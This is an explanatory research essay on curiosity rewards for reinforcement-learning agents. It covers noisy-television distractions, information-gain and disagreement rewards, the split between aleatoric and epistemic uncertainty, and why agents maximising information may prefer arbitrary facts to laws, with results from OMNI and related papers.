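All of these comparisons change the reward. Testing the effect of greater capability would require keeping the reward fixed and varying the agent. Experiments that keep the agent fixed and change only the reward are easier to find.

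*CIG* (Joseph, Fechner and colleagues, 2026) compared exploration rewards using agents with the same network sizes and training procedure. All were built on DreamerV2, a system that learns a model of its world and practises in imagined sequences of about 15 steps. In three gridworld tasks, the experiments added a noise source that the agent could trigger. Agents rewarded by random network distillation, inverse-dynamics features or either of two novelty rewards then had almost no successes on any of the tasks, and neither did a hybrid that multiplied one of the novelty rewards by ensemble disagreement. The two agents rewarded by ensemble disagreement alone kept succeeding. They outperformed both novelty agents under noise, even though one of those agents had about twice as many successes as either of them on one of the tasks without noise.

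One of the two surviving rewards was that of Sekar and colleagues. The other, called conditional information gain, is new:

reward at step t = log( disagreement at t − part already explained by earlier steps + noise floor )

If an agent imagines walking past the same unfamiliar junction three times, a plain disagreement reward gives it full credit each time. The new reward gives full credit only for the first visit, as a correct calculation of information gain would. The agent using it had more successes than the plain disagreement agent on all three noisy gridworld tasks. In a noisy maze with a simulated four-legged robot, it kept nearly all of its coverage, while the plain disagreement agent lost some.

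That last result is a reason to doubt Joseph and colleagues' claim that ensembles are immune to noise by construction. Members of an ensemble can disagree a great deal about noise until they have learned its average. The derivation of the new reward also assumes noise of equal strength everywhere, as the theorem of Hou and colleagues does, so the reward's robustness to a noisy television rests on experiment rather than on the derivation. Noise did little harm in a button-pressing puzzle, where random network distillation kept most of its coverage with the distractor and the hybrid reward did better with noise than without, which the researchers could not explain.

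*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) removes learning from the problem and works out which behaviour is optimal for each reward. Its main example is a machine with an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At startup the agent must choose one of two permanent modes. In inspection mode it immediately finds out whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the machine's display stays off. In play mode the display stays on, showing a digit the agent controls and a colour picked by a fair coin. The agent hears the alarm in both modes and already knows how the display works, so the display can teach it nothing.

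In either mode the first observation has 2 bits of entropy. After that, play mode adds 1 bit of pure randomness at every second step. An agent rewarded for surprise therefore chooses to play, whatever its discount rate. So does an agent rewarded for observations it has seen less often, if it sums its reward over at least 64 steps. An information-gain agent starts with 2 bits of uncertainty about the alarm. Inspection resolves 1 bit immediately, while play mode resolves neither until later, so the agent inspects whenever it discounts the future or has a finite horizon. With an infinite horizon and no discounting, it is indifferent, because it expects to gain both bits eventually in either mode.

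The agents in this example plan and apply Bayes' rule perfectly, but the ones with the wrong reward still watch the display. At least in principle, better inference or longer planning won't stop agents rewarded for surprise from seeking noise, because seeking noise is optimal under that reward.

For rewards that fade on noise, greater capability could plausibly help by making them fade sooner, but the evidence is thin. In Super Mario Bros., the first 2018 paper by Burda and colleagues compared agents that collected experience from 128 parallel copies of the game with agents that used 2,048. The agents with 2,048 copies did much better and discovered 11 levels. In the second paper, agents with random network distillation scored more in Montezuma's Revenge as the number of copies grew, over runs of 0.5, 2 and 16 billion frames. Neither game had an added noise source, and the Mario agents were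 rewarded for prediction error, which attracts agents to noise because of the objective itself.

Longer training with noise has had opposite effects in different experiments. The maze agents of Burda and colleagues, which also had a goal reward, sometimes escaped their television in long runs. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found the reverse in the Atari game Bank Heist, which has an unintended noise source. The player drives a getaway car through mazes and robs banks, which reappear in random places each time the car leaves a maze and returns. An agent with inverse-dynamics features learned to drive in and out of the maze repeatedly, dropping dynamite whose explosions it couldn't predict. As it learned to do this, the share of the maze it covered fell sharply.

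The agent's game score rose at the same time, because new banks sometimes appeared on top of its car. A researcher who measured exploration by score would have concluded that the agent was improving. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues subtracted the estimated variance from its reward, the agent covered more of the maze but scored less.

A direct test would train small and large networks with the same reward and the same noisy television, then measure how long each agent watches it. None of the papers discussed here reports this test among its main results. Agents have become better at ignoring noise since 2018, but that improvement came from better rewards, and how much a larger network adds to a good reward is unknown.

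### Language models rewarded for information gain

In 2026 several groups began to train agents based on large language models with a reward they call information gain. *InfoMem* (2026) trains a model that reads a long text in pieces and keeps a running memory of it. For a question x with correct answer y and a final memory M, the reward is

gain = (1/|y|) · [ log P(y | x, M) − log P(y | x, no memory) ]

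where |y| is the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model handles) in the answer. If the memory raises the typical probability of each token from 0.2 to 0.8, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39. The model receives this reward only on attempts where its final answer is correct. *Agentic Conversational Search with Contextualized Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an even simpler measure, which is how much of the correct answer appears in the text that the model's searches bring back.

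These agents have little reason to seek noise, because random text does not make the correct answer more likely and is unlikely to contain it. But this depends on having an answer key, which an agent exploring without a question lacks. The reward here depends on one fact that the designers already know, whereas the earlier agents' information gain covers everything about the world that the agent doesn't know.

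*Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward* (2026) defines information gain as the fall in a model's uncertainty about an answer, and notes that this can be negative, because misleading search results can make the model less certain. A perfect Bayesian's uncertainty can also rise after a single observation, but it never rises on average, and language models don't have that guarantee. Experiments with rewards tied to a known answer can't show whether a language model with open-ended curiosity would dwell on random text, and there appears to be no direct experiment on this.

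### What the noise tests leave out

The noise tests described here distract the agent with fresh random input, such as new pixels, a photograph drawn at random or numbers from a random generator. An agent could memorise a fixed set of photographs, but it could never learn which one comes next. The tests therefore show whether an agent can leave something that can't be learned, but not how it would handle learnable trivia, such as a wall that shows a new but fixed sequence of random digits each day. A learning-progress agent would earn reward from that wall each day until it had memorised the sequence, then return the next day to learn the new one.

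## Can an agent tell uncertainty it can remove from uncertainty it cannot?

An information-gain agent stops seeking static only if it classifies the static as aleatoric, meaning uncertainty it cannot remove. The entropy decomposition separates aleatoric from removable uncertainty exactly, but both terms depend on the agent's hypotheses, so two agents can make identical predictions about a coin and still disagree about whether there is anything to learn from it.

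### The same coin under different hypotheses

An agent could have hypotheses that are complete histories of a coin. Each hypothesis lists the result of every toss the coin will ever make, and the agent thinks all the lists equally likely. For 100 tosses there are 2^100 lists. Half of them start with heads, so the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 and the first toss has an entropy of 1 bit. But each list predicts the toss with certainty, so the aleatoric part of that entropy is zero and the whole bit is expected information gain. If the coin lands heads, the agent throws out every list that starts with tails, and the next toss halves what remains. The agent gains exactly one bit from each of the 100 tosses.

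A second agent has only one hypothesis, that the coin is fair. It also gives heads a probability of 1/2 on every toss, but its whole bit of uncertainty is aleatoric, so its information gain is always zero. No record of tosses could show that one agent predicts better than the other.

An agent that is unsure which of these views is right also cannot find out by tossing the coin. Suppose it gives probability w to the fair-coin hypothesis and spreads the other 1 − w evenly over the lists. The results of n tosses have probability 2^−n under the fair-coin hypothesis, and the same probability under the lists taken together. Bayes' rule therefore leaves w unchanged, and every toss yields 1 − w bits of information gain.

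| What the agent considers possible | Entropy of the next toss | Expected gain, first toss | Expected gain after 1,000 tosses, half heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin is fair | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| Any bias from 0 to 1, uniform prior | 1 bit | 0.279 bits | 0.0007 bits |
| Fair coin (w = 1/2) or any complete history | 1 bit | 0.5 bits | 0.5 bits |
| Any complete history | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If a designer replaces an agent's hypotheses with more detailed ones that give the same overall predictions, uncertainty can only move from aleatoric to epistemic, because extra detail can't on average make the next observation harder to predict. In the extreme case, each hypothesis is a complete history, and no aleatoric uncertainty is left. An agent with these hypotheses treats a future coin toss as something to learn, just like a written record of past tosses, whereas most agents treat only the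 record that way.

The results about KL-KSA avoid the problem by requiring a countable class of hypotheses. There are uncountably many endless sequences of tosses, so a countable class must leave some out. It also can't give infinitely many members equal probability, so some sequences get much more weight than others. A truly random coin sooner or later contradicts each sequence in the class, so if the fair-coin hypothesis has any prior weight, it ends up with nearly all of the agent's belief. An agent with a finite lifetime lacks this protection, because a life of N tosses has only 2^N possible histories and a prior can give them all equal probability.

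Under de Finetti's representation theorem, if someone's beliefs about an endless series of coin tosses don't depend on the order of the results, those beliefs are equivalent to beliefs about a coin of unknown bias. *It's all in your head* (2026) uses the theorem to argue that degrees of belief can describe randomness as well as ignorance. The agent that considers the lists equally likely meets the theorem's condition, and its beliefs are equivalent to certainty that the coin is fair. A designer might well prefer that description because it is much shorter, but the information-gain reward doesn't include that preference.

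### What the agent is able to observe

The split between removable and irremovable uncertainty also depends on what the agent can measure. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, give the example of a model that uses a house's price and floor area to predict whether it will sell within a month. Many houses with the same price and area have different outcomes, so the model faces a lot of aleatoric uncertainty, but adding the location explains much of it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about a coin toss, which is no longer random to someone who knows the coin's full physical state.

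Sale, Bülte and colleagues (2026), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need for Dynamical Systems?*, discuss a pendulum that a person releases by hand. If the question is where it started on one occasion, the starting angle is a fixed unknown, and a better sensor would reduce the uncertainty. If the question is about releases in general, the same spread of angles is aleatoric, because each release is a little different. They also describe systems in which no amount of observation can distinguish certain states. The system is in one of those states, so uncertainty about which one is epistemic, even though it is permanent.

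*Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot that receives an ambiguous question. The chatbot cannot reduce its uncertainty about the answer using only the words it has so far, but it can by asking the user a follow-up question. The paper draws on the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels "aleatoric" (irreducible) and "epistemic" (reducible) only show others which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce.

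### A bit that ordinary data cannot remove

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty conflicts with its usual measure. Epistemic uncertainty is usually defined as the part of the uncertainty that more data would remove, but it is measured as the mutual information between hypothesis and observation, the term I(θ ; o | h, a) in the decomposition.

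The proof uses a small world with two regions. A hidden bit J is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In region 0, every observation is a fair coin flip whatever J is, while in region 1 every observation equals J. The learner gets data only from region 0 and has to predict an observation in region 1.

The learner's uncertainty about that observation is log 2, which is 1 bit or about 0.693 nats, the unit Young uses. Someone who knew J would predict the observation perfectly, so none of the uncertainty is aleatoric. The flips in region 0 carry no information about J, so the epistemic term stays at log 2 however many of them the learner sees. A single observation in region 1 reduces it to zero.

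By the definition, this uncertainty can't be epistemic, because more data doesn't remove it. By the measure, it is entirely epistemic. Young's way out is to say which data the learner is able to collect, and this gives three categories:

- aleatoric uncertainty, which remains even for someone who knows the true hypothesis
- sample-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which more data from the same source would remove
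- mechanism-reducible epistemic uncertainty, which only data from a different source would remove

The result also holds when region 1 is noisy. If observations there match J only 90% of the time, the epistemic term starts at 0.368 nats. Observations in region 0 still leave it unchanged, while ten observations in region 1 reduce it to at most about 0.006 nats. Ordinary data reveal nothing about J only if they never come from region 1. If one observation in a million does, ordinary data will eventually reveal J, but by Young's bound at least a quarter of the original uncertainty remains after 780,000 observations.

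Unlike Young's learner, an information-gain agent chooses where to look. With the right hypotheses, it would calculate a gain of zero in region 0 and a positive gain in region 1, and go to region 1. If it couldn't get there, it wouldn't learn J, but it would still get no reward from the flips. The construction is therefore a problem for a system that responds to a high epistemic score by collecting more of the same data, but it isn't a counterexample to the claim about ideal agents.

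Young also derives the exact value of an observation Z for predicting a target. Leaving out the data already seen, it is

fall in epistemic uncertainty about the target = I(J ; Z) − I(J ; Z | target)

The first term is ordinary information gain. The second is what Z would still reveal about J to someone who already knew the target. An observation can therefore teach the learner a lot about the hidden hypothesis but be useless for the prediction someone wants. The difference can even be negative. In one simulation, ordinary data raised the epistemic term from 0.0115 nats after 2 observations to 0.0145 after 32. An information-gain agent with no target uses only the first term.

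Young shows that when ordinary data can't help, the epistemic term never falls as those data accumulate, so a significant fall means that they can help. This provides a limited test, which gave the right answer in all ten runs on each of two simulated problems. A flat curve is only weak evidence that ordinary data can't help, since the term might be falling slowly. The test also needs hypotheses that the experimenter knows in advance.

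### When an ensemble agrees too soon

Agents that use ensembles treat disagreement between networks as a proxy for the epistemic term. Young proves that under some kinds of training the disagreement can fall to zero while the true term stays positive. Suppose each network trains on many random versions of the two-region world, with J drawn afresh each time. The best prediction for region 1 is then 50%, since the data contain no information about J. Good training leads every network to that prediction, so they stop disagreeing.

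In the experiment, region 1 had 10% noise, so the true epistemic term was 0.368 nats throughout. Averaged over ten repeats, the disagreement within ensembles of eight small networks was 0.231 nats after 10 training steps and 0.00035 nats after 30,000, about a thousandth of the true value. In an ensemble that properly represented the learner's beliefs, half the networks would have predicted 10% and the other half 90%.

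Heiss and colleagues compare the two situations to a patient who consults several doctors. In one, every doctor says the case is too uncertain to diagnose. In the other, the doctors give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. The fully trained networks in Young's experiment resemble the first group of doctors because they all make similarly uncertain predictions. Their uncertainty therefore looks entirely aleatoric, even though enough observations in region 1 would remove more than half of it.

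It isn't clear how far this applies to curious agents, because the collapse requires networks that have trained across many possible worlds, and the ensembles in most curiosity experiments learn from one agent's experience of one world. Young has a separate result for that situation, which covers linear models with more parameters than data. In these models, the variance of the ensemble's predictions depends on the scale α of the random starting weights, but the true uncertainty depends on the scale τ of the prior. The ensemble's estimate is therefore off by a factor of (α/τ)², so starting weights ten times too large make it a hundred times too large.

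In this linear case the factor is the same everywhere, so an agent that only ranked places by disagreement would still rank them correctly. The error would matter if the agent weighed curiosity against some other reward. In neural networks the factor may differ from place to place. Heiss and colleagues list batch size, learning rate, weight decay, dropout and initialisation among the settings that change an ensemble's spread, and note that designers usually choose them without considering the spread.

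There is also evidence that standard estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty move together. Kirchhof and colleagues report that Mucsányi and others tested twelve methods and found rank correlations between the two of 0.8 to 0.999. The epistemic estimates were about as good as the aleatoric ones at predicting where human annotators disagree. This is worrying for curious agents because annotator disagreement is a form of noise. These were classification tasks, though, and an agent that spends hours in front of a television collects far more data on it than a classifier does on any single image.

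### Is the distinction worth keeping?

Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, want to replace the distinction because researchers use the two terms for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the entropy of the process behind the training data, the entropy of the data used for evaluation, the average entropy that each hypothesis leaves, and the entropy of a model's prediction after unlimited data. These can all differ. For the coin with a uniform prior, the average over hypotheses is 0.721 bits before the first toss. After unlimited tosses, the entropy of the prediction is 1 bit if the coin is fair and zero if it has two heads. The 0.721 bits describe the agent's beliefs and may be far from the coin's actual entropy.

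Expected information gain has the same weakness. Bickford Smith and colleagues treat it as an estimate of how far the agent's uncertainty will eventually fall. They note that the estimate is sometimes poor because the agent has to predict future data using a model that may be wrong.

Their alternative defines an agent's uncertainty as the loss it expects from the best action available, given its beliefs. The reducible part is the amount by which further data would lower that loss, so it depends on the loss function, the learning method and the policy for collecting data. Young's two regions show why the policy matters, since J is learnable only under a policy that visits region 1.

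Bickford Smith and colleagues compared expected information gain with predictive entropy as ways to choose training data. In the setups they studied, information gain was often the worse estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty, yet it chose better data. They suggest that it tracks what the learner will gain from its next observation, which is what the learner needs to know when choosing that observation. Information gain still isn't the ideal rule, as Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* that the optimal strategies for active learning (choosing which data to label) don't coincide with the usual epistemic scores.

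Sale and Hüllermeier, who also worked on the pendulum paper, defended the distinction with Kotelevskii and Panov in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026), Sale and colleagues blame the trouble on the limits of current mathematical frameworks. Alamri and colleagues take a position in between, arguing that the two measures follow from the modeller's choice of loss and so don't need a separate definition.

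The best argument for keeping the distinction comes from control, the problem of choosing actions that steer a system. Sale and colleagues point out that a controller can reduce epistemic uncertainty by acting on the system but can't reduce aleatoric uncertainty, so the two call for different actions. A controller that confused them would waste effort probing noise, or would guard against uncertainty it could have removed. A curious agent also has to choose at every step whether to probe an uncertainty or guard against it.

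The two sides agree on more than their titles suggest. Sale and colleagues accept that the label depends on the task and the modelling assumptions, and Bickford Smith and colleagues still divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. For a particular agent, with its hypotheses, learning method and available actions, there is a definite answer to how much the next observation will change its beliefs. The critics mainly object to the idea that a television is noisy in itself, whoever is watching. People who say that a capable agent will recognise noise tend to rely on that mistaken idea.

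### How capability moves the boundary

More data and better inference help an agent recognize noise. An agent that knows little about a source also doesn't know how noisy it is, so its early estimates of the uncertainty it can remove and the uncertainty it cannot can both be far off. In the simple models that Bickford Smith and colleagues tested, the error in the information-gain estimate went away as the number of observations grew from 1 to 1,000.

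Other kinds of capability move the boundary the opposite way. Suppose an input x is drawn uniformly from between −1 and 1, and the outcome is exactly x². For an agent that considers only straight lines, the best fit is a flat line at 1/3, and the outcomes scatter around it with a variance of about 0.089. More data never reduces this scatter, so the agent classes it as noise, even though x fully determines the outcome. An agent that also considers parabolas learns the rule from a few points. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the general point that a richer model can turn apparent noise into structure by tracking hidden variables.

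The straight-line agent also cannot represent its mistake, because both terms of the decomposition assume that its hypothesis class is adequate. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) uses the term "ontological uncertainty" for doubt about whether the variables and models are adequate. An agent that maximises expected information gain within a fixed class gets no reward for resolving that doubt.

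New instruments can have the same effect as new hypotheses. Young gives an example with two independent fair bits, J and a target, and a sensor that reports whether they match. Before the agent reads the sensor, knowing J would not help it predict the target, so its one bit of uncertainty about the target is all aleatoric. After it reads the sensor, learning J would tell it the target, so the whole bit is epistemic. The total hasn't changed, but the agent now has a reason to find out J. More computation can also reveal structure in sequences that only look random, such as the digits of π.

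If the coin-tossing agent gets a fast camera that lets it predict each toss with 90% accuracy, the entropy of a toss falls from 1 bit to about 0.47 bits. The effect on the agent's interest in the coin depends, again, on its hypotheses. If they concern only the physical law that links the coin's spin to the way it lands, the agent learns the law and loses interest. If they also cover the exact spin of each toss, every toss gives the agent something new to learn, so the camera makes the coin more attractive.

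The forum post *Aleatoric Uncertainty Is A Skill Issue* treats every noise floor as the modeller's choice, though a useful one in practice: "The universe didn't put a noise floor there. You did." This is probably too strong, since on the standard account of quantum mechanics, when a radioactive atom decays is random for every observer. But it fairly describes most of the noise an agent would meet, including static generated by a computer program.

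### What a wrong split does to the agent

An agent can mistake something learnable for noise and abandon it too early, as the straight-line agent does with the parabola. An agent rewarded by Young's collapsed ensemble would likewise have little reason to visit region 1. Such errors are hard to detect from outside. Young notes that a 50% prediction for region 1 passes every check of calibration, the match between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, because it is right half the time over many worlds. Noisy-television tests would catch an agent that had lost interest in everything, because it would explore very little, but they could easily miss one that had given up on a single learnable subject.

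An agent can also mistake noise for something learnable, and even a small error then has a large effect because noise contains so many bits. A frame of the 42 by 42 static described earlier has 14,112 bits of entropy. If the agent counted just 0.002% of this as epistemic, it would value each frame as much as the first toss of a new coin, about 0.28 bits. When the error comes from too little data, it shrinks as the agent sees more, as ensemble disagreement about static does.

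An agent can apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still never correct an error in its prior. For example, an agent might be 99% sure the static is random and spread the remaining 1% evenly over every complete history the screen could show in the agent's lifetime. It would expect to gain about 141 bits from every frame, and no frame would ever change the 1%, so faster computation or longer observation would not make it look away.

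## What is left to learn once noise is ignored?

An agent with exact inference could tell removable from irremovable uncertainty without error, and would stop watching the static after a few frames. It might still spend its time on learnable trivia, because its reward depends on how many bits it gains, not on how important they are.

The hypothetical example below shows how large this effect can be. Its figures are calculated from the definition of information gain, not taken from a published experiment.

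### A million covered coins

Someone has tossed 1,000,000 fair coins once each, glued each coin to a wall the way it landed, and covered it. Nobody will toss the coins again, and nothing else depends on how they fell. An experiment beside the wall reveals which of 1,024 equally likely laws governs how a new material conducts heat.

Identifying the law gives the agent 10 bits of information. Each candidate law starts with a probability of 1/1,024 and the experiment raises one of them to 1, so the KL divergence between the new and old beliefs is log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits.

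How much the agent can learn from the wall depends on its hypotheses about the coins. If it treats every possible pattern of heads and tails as a separate, equally likely hypothesis, each coin yields 1 bit, and the whole wall yields 1,000,000 bits. Each toss also yielded 1 bit for the agent whose hypotheses specified every future toss.

If the agent's only hypothesis is that the coins were set by chance, looking at the wall teaches it nothing about that hypothesis, because it is already certain of it.

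An agent might also be 99% sure that chance set the coins and spread the other 1% evenly over the patterns. As with tossed coins, no result changes the 99%, but the whole 1% ends up on the one pattern the agent finds. The gain is

0.99 · log₂(0.99 / 0.99) + 0.01 · log₂(0.01 / (0.01 · 2^−1,000,000)) = 0 + 0.01 · 1,000,000 = 10,000 bits

| Hypotheses about the wall | Gain per coin | Gain from the whole wall | Compared with the law |
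|---|---|---|---|
| Every pattern, equally likely | 1 bit | 1,000,000 bits | 100,000 times as much |
| Chance (99%) or any pattern (1%) | 0.01 bits | 10,000 bits | 1,000 times as much |
| Chance only | 0 | 0 | nothing |

Suppose an agent is 99.999% sure of the chance hypothesis and the patterns share the remaining 0.001% of its prior. It would still value a wall of a million meaningless coins as highly as a law of nature.

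An agent given only the chance hypothesis would remember each coin it had seen and correctly predict a second look, treating the first look as the moment when chance decided how the coin landed. But the same treatment would make it indifferent to the contents of any closed box, including one that held the instructions for the heat experiment. The KL agent in Aslanides's wide-class gridworlds explored so thoroughly because its hypotheses covered what was on each tile. A designer who wants an agent to find out where things are has to let some arrangements of the world count as hypotheses, and how the coins landed is also an arrangement of the world.

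### Laws and states

The agent learns a law from the heat experiment, meaning a regularity that holds in many situations, and a state from the wall, meaning how things happen to be in one place. Knowing the law improves the agent's predictions for every piece of the material it ever heats, whereas knowing how coin 500,000 landed improves only its prediction about that coin. Information gain doesn't reflect this difference because it rewards the agent for the law once, when the agent learns it, and the reward is 10 bits whether the agent uses the law a million times or never.

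States can matter a great deal. A doctor needs to know which patient has an allergy, which can't be worked out from general laws of medicine. The coins are learnable trivia because they have no bearing on anything else.

Researchers in algorithmic information theory, which measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it, have looked for a way to separate structure from noise. *Meaningful Information*, by Paul Vitányi, divides the information in an object into useful regularity and an accidental remainder. Vitányi notes that the regularity can be expressed in several ways, depending on the class of models. *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* gives the example of data described in two parts. The meaningful part is a program for the laws of gravity, and the accidental part is a record of the particular settings under which someone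 made the observations.

*Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* uses nearly the same example but groups the settings with the laws, so only the measurement errors are left over. Neither choice is a mistake, because the line between law and state depends on how the researcher sets up the model.

### What the 2013 theorem covers

Orseau and colleagues proved in 2013 that KL-KSA does not treat noise as information. Their theorem holds for any countable class and any prior, so it covers all three versions of the wall and is consistent with a value of zero, 10,000 or 1,000,000 bits.

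If chance is the only hypothesis, the coins are noise in the theorem's sense and the agent ignores them. If the agent's hypotheses include the patterns, the true pattern is part of the unknown environment. The agent is designed to learn its environment, and the proof that it learns to predict the results of actions it hasn't taken is then a reason to expect it to uncover coins. A covered coin has the same odds as a coin in the air, but only the covered coin can already have a settled result that the agent's hypotheses describe.

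The theorem's most interesting class, which contains all computable stochastic environments, includes both kinds of hypothesis. For each pattern there is a program that simply lists it. Such a program is about a million bits long, so it has a tiny weight in a prior based on Solomonoff's, but there are 2^1,000,000 of these programs, and the two factors cancel. By a rough count, if a listing program needs d bits of instructions beyond those of the chance program, plus one bit per coin, all the listing programs together have about 2^−d times the weight of the chance program. With d = 20 the agent expects to gain about 1 bit from the wall, and with d = 7 it expects roughly 7,800. Whether an agent ignores the wall or prefers it to the law may therefore depend on a few instructions in the programming language behind the prior.

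### Why arbitrary facts are worth more bits

A regularity takes few bits to learn because a short description of it covers many observations, while arbitrary facts have to be learned one by one. Suppose the agent is looking at a wall of a million covered coins. It gives probability 1/4 to the coins alternating starting with heads, 1/4 to their alternating starting with tails, and spreads the remaining 1/2 evenly over all possible sequences. If the coins do alternate, uncovering them all yields about 2 bits. After 20 coins that fit the rule, the agent is about 500,000 to 1 confident of it, and the next coin yields almost no information. If the wall has no pattern, uncovering it yields 1,000,001 bits. A human visitor would probably find the alternating wall more interesting, at least briefly, but the agent gains about 500,000 times as much information from the patternless one.

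Nearly all walls are patternless. There are fewer than 2^999,980 descriptions shorter than 999,980 bits, so fewer than one pattern in a million can have a description that short. In Herrmann and Schmidhuber's terms, a typical wall is algorithmically random relative to what the agent already knows, meaning it contains no regularity and adds only irreducible noise to the agent's compressed history.

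Laws with adjustable constants are cheap too. *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation* (2015) proves an upper limit on how much an experimenter can expect to learn about n unknown constants in t trials, whichever trials the experimenter chooses:

expected gain ≤ n · log t + c

where c does not depend on t. The proof assumes that the constants lie in a bounded range and that a small change in them makes only a small change to the logarithm of each outcome's probability. It divides the range into at most a constant times tⁿ cells, each no wider than 1/t. Finding the right cell takes at most n · log t bits plus a constant. Inside a cell the predictions are so similar that t more trials can add only another constant.

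For a law with three unknown constants, a million trials can yield at most about 60 bits plus a constant. A coin of unknown bias has one unknown constant, and a million tosses yield only about 9.4 bits, well within the limit. But a million covered coins yield a million bits if each pattern of heads and tails counts as a separate hypothesis. The information in laws grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, while the information in arbitrary records grows in proportion to it. An agent that maximises total bits over a long life will therefore get most of them from records.

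### Dull tasks in a crafting game

No published experiment appears to use a wall of coins, but researchers who train agents on large collections of tasks have met the same problem. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) argued in *OMNI* that choosing tasks by learning progress still leaves "countless learnable yet uninteresting tasks". Their example is a robot that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each arrangement is a new skill of suitable difficulty, so the robot keeps making progress and never moves on to other tasks.

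Learning progress here means progress in skills rather than predictions. The training program keeps a fast and a slow running average of the agent's success rate at each task, and picks tasks more often when the two differ. It counts falling success as well as rising success, so that the agent returns to skills it is forgetting. It also gives more weight to changes at low success rates, so a rise from 0 to 10% counts for 0.5 and a rise from 90% to 100% for about 0.01.

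The first test used Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools. Zhang and colleagues treated 15 tasks, such as collecting wood or making an iron pickaxe, as interesting. They added 90 dull tasks that repeat these with a number attached ("collect 7 wood") and 1,023 tasks at which the agent always fails. The second test used BabyAI, a grid of small rooms where the agent follows written instructions. The instructions come in four kinds, and chains of up to five of them make 1,364 tasks.

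A language model, GPT-3 in Crafter and GPT-4 in BabyAI, then judged which tasks were interesting. The program labels the task the agent does best as interesting and asks the model which remaining tasks would be boring for a player who can already do it. It sets those aside, labels the best remaining task as interesting, and repeats until every task has a label. In Crafter, once collecting wood is labelled interesting, the model labels collecting 2 to 10 wood boring, and the next interesting task might be placing a table. The program then multiplies the weight of each boring task by 0.001, so the agent rarely practises it.

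The third test used AI2-THOR, a realistic 3D kitchen where the number of possible tasks is unlimited. GPT-4 proposed new tasks during training and wrote the code that checked whether the agent had completed them. The table gives medians over ten runs. A task counts as learned at a success rate of 20% in the first two environments and 60% in the kitchen.

| Result | Random choice of tasks | Learning progress | Learning progress and language model |
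|---|---|---|---|
| Crafter: interesting tasks learned, of 15 | 3 | 9 | 14 |
| Crafter: interesting and dull tasks learned, of 105 | 4 | 55 | 82 |
| Crafter: average success on interesting tasks | 10% | 52% | 78% |
| BabyAI: tasks learned, of 1,364 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Kitchen: tasks learned | 0 | 2 | 13 |

The Crafter result is the most useful one here. Learning progress steered the agent away from the 1,023 impossible tasks, as its supporters promise, but the agent then divided its practice between the interesting tasks and their dull variants.

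The harm was milder than the wall example would suggest, however. The agent guided by learning progress alone still learned 9 of the 15 interesting tasks. Adding the language model also raised the number of dull tasks it learned from about 46 to about 68, even though it hardly practised them. Unlike uncovering a coin, which doesn't help with the next one, these dull tasks share a skill with the interesting ones. An agent that is good at collecting wood can collect seven pieces.

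It is also unclear how much of the judgement came from the language model. Zhang and colleagues chose the dull tasks themselves, and all three worked examples in the GPT-3 prompt marked numbered repeats of a mastered task as uninteresting, so the model was partly applying a rule from its prompt. GPT-4 received no examples in the kitchen, but the two baselines there drew on randomly generated tasks, most of which were too hard for the agent. Much of GPT-4's advantage may therefore have come from proposing easier tasks.

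Two further Crafter experiments changed which tasks counted as boring. One added pairs of interesting tasks, such as collecting wood and making a stone pickaxe. The agent with the language model learned 11 of the 15 interesting tasks, against 9 with learning progress alone, in runs 30% as long as the main ones. The other added synonyms, such as "gather wood" for "collect wood". GPT-3 labelled these boring, but the agent had no prior knowledge of English and had to learn each wording separately. It learned 307 tasks with the model's help, hardly more than the 302 it learned without. When the prompt explained that the agent didn't understand synonyms, it learned 393, about the same as with a hand-written list of interesting tasks (389). Whether a task is trivial depends on what the learner already knows, so a model that is wrong about the learner will discard the wrong tasks.

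These agents were rewarded for completing their assigned tasks, and learning progress only determined which tasks they were assigned. The experiments are fairly good evidence that learning progress alone is a poor guide to what is worth learning, but they didn't include an agent that maximises information gain.

### Later work on the same problem

*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method by using language models to code whole environments as well as rewards, so that in principle an agent could train on any task a computer can simulate. This adds dull tasks as well as interesting ones, so the method relies more on the model's judgement of which are interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber doubt that a judgement learned from human writing will suit a learner unlike a human.

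*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for an observer if what it produces is both novel and learnable. The output is novel if, however much the observer has learned, something harder to predict will come later, and learnable if seeing more of the past makes the rest easier to predict. One of the paper's examples is a television that occasionally switches to an arbitrary new kind of noise. Each switch may bring something novel, but the television isn't learnable because earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

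The wall fails the same test, since the first 999,999 coins don't help anyone predict the last. An agent that wanted learnable things would therefore ignore it. The definition works less well for subjects that are internally coherent but connect to little else. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, which beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it keeps surprising human players and they can learn from it. They also say that this kind of self-play can't by itself produce science that needs insight from different fields. In their definition, the observer's choice of loss function determines what counts as interesting, so choosing the loss still requires deciding what is important.

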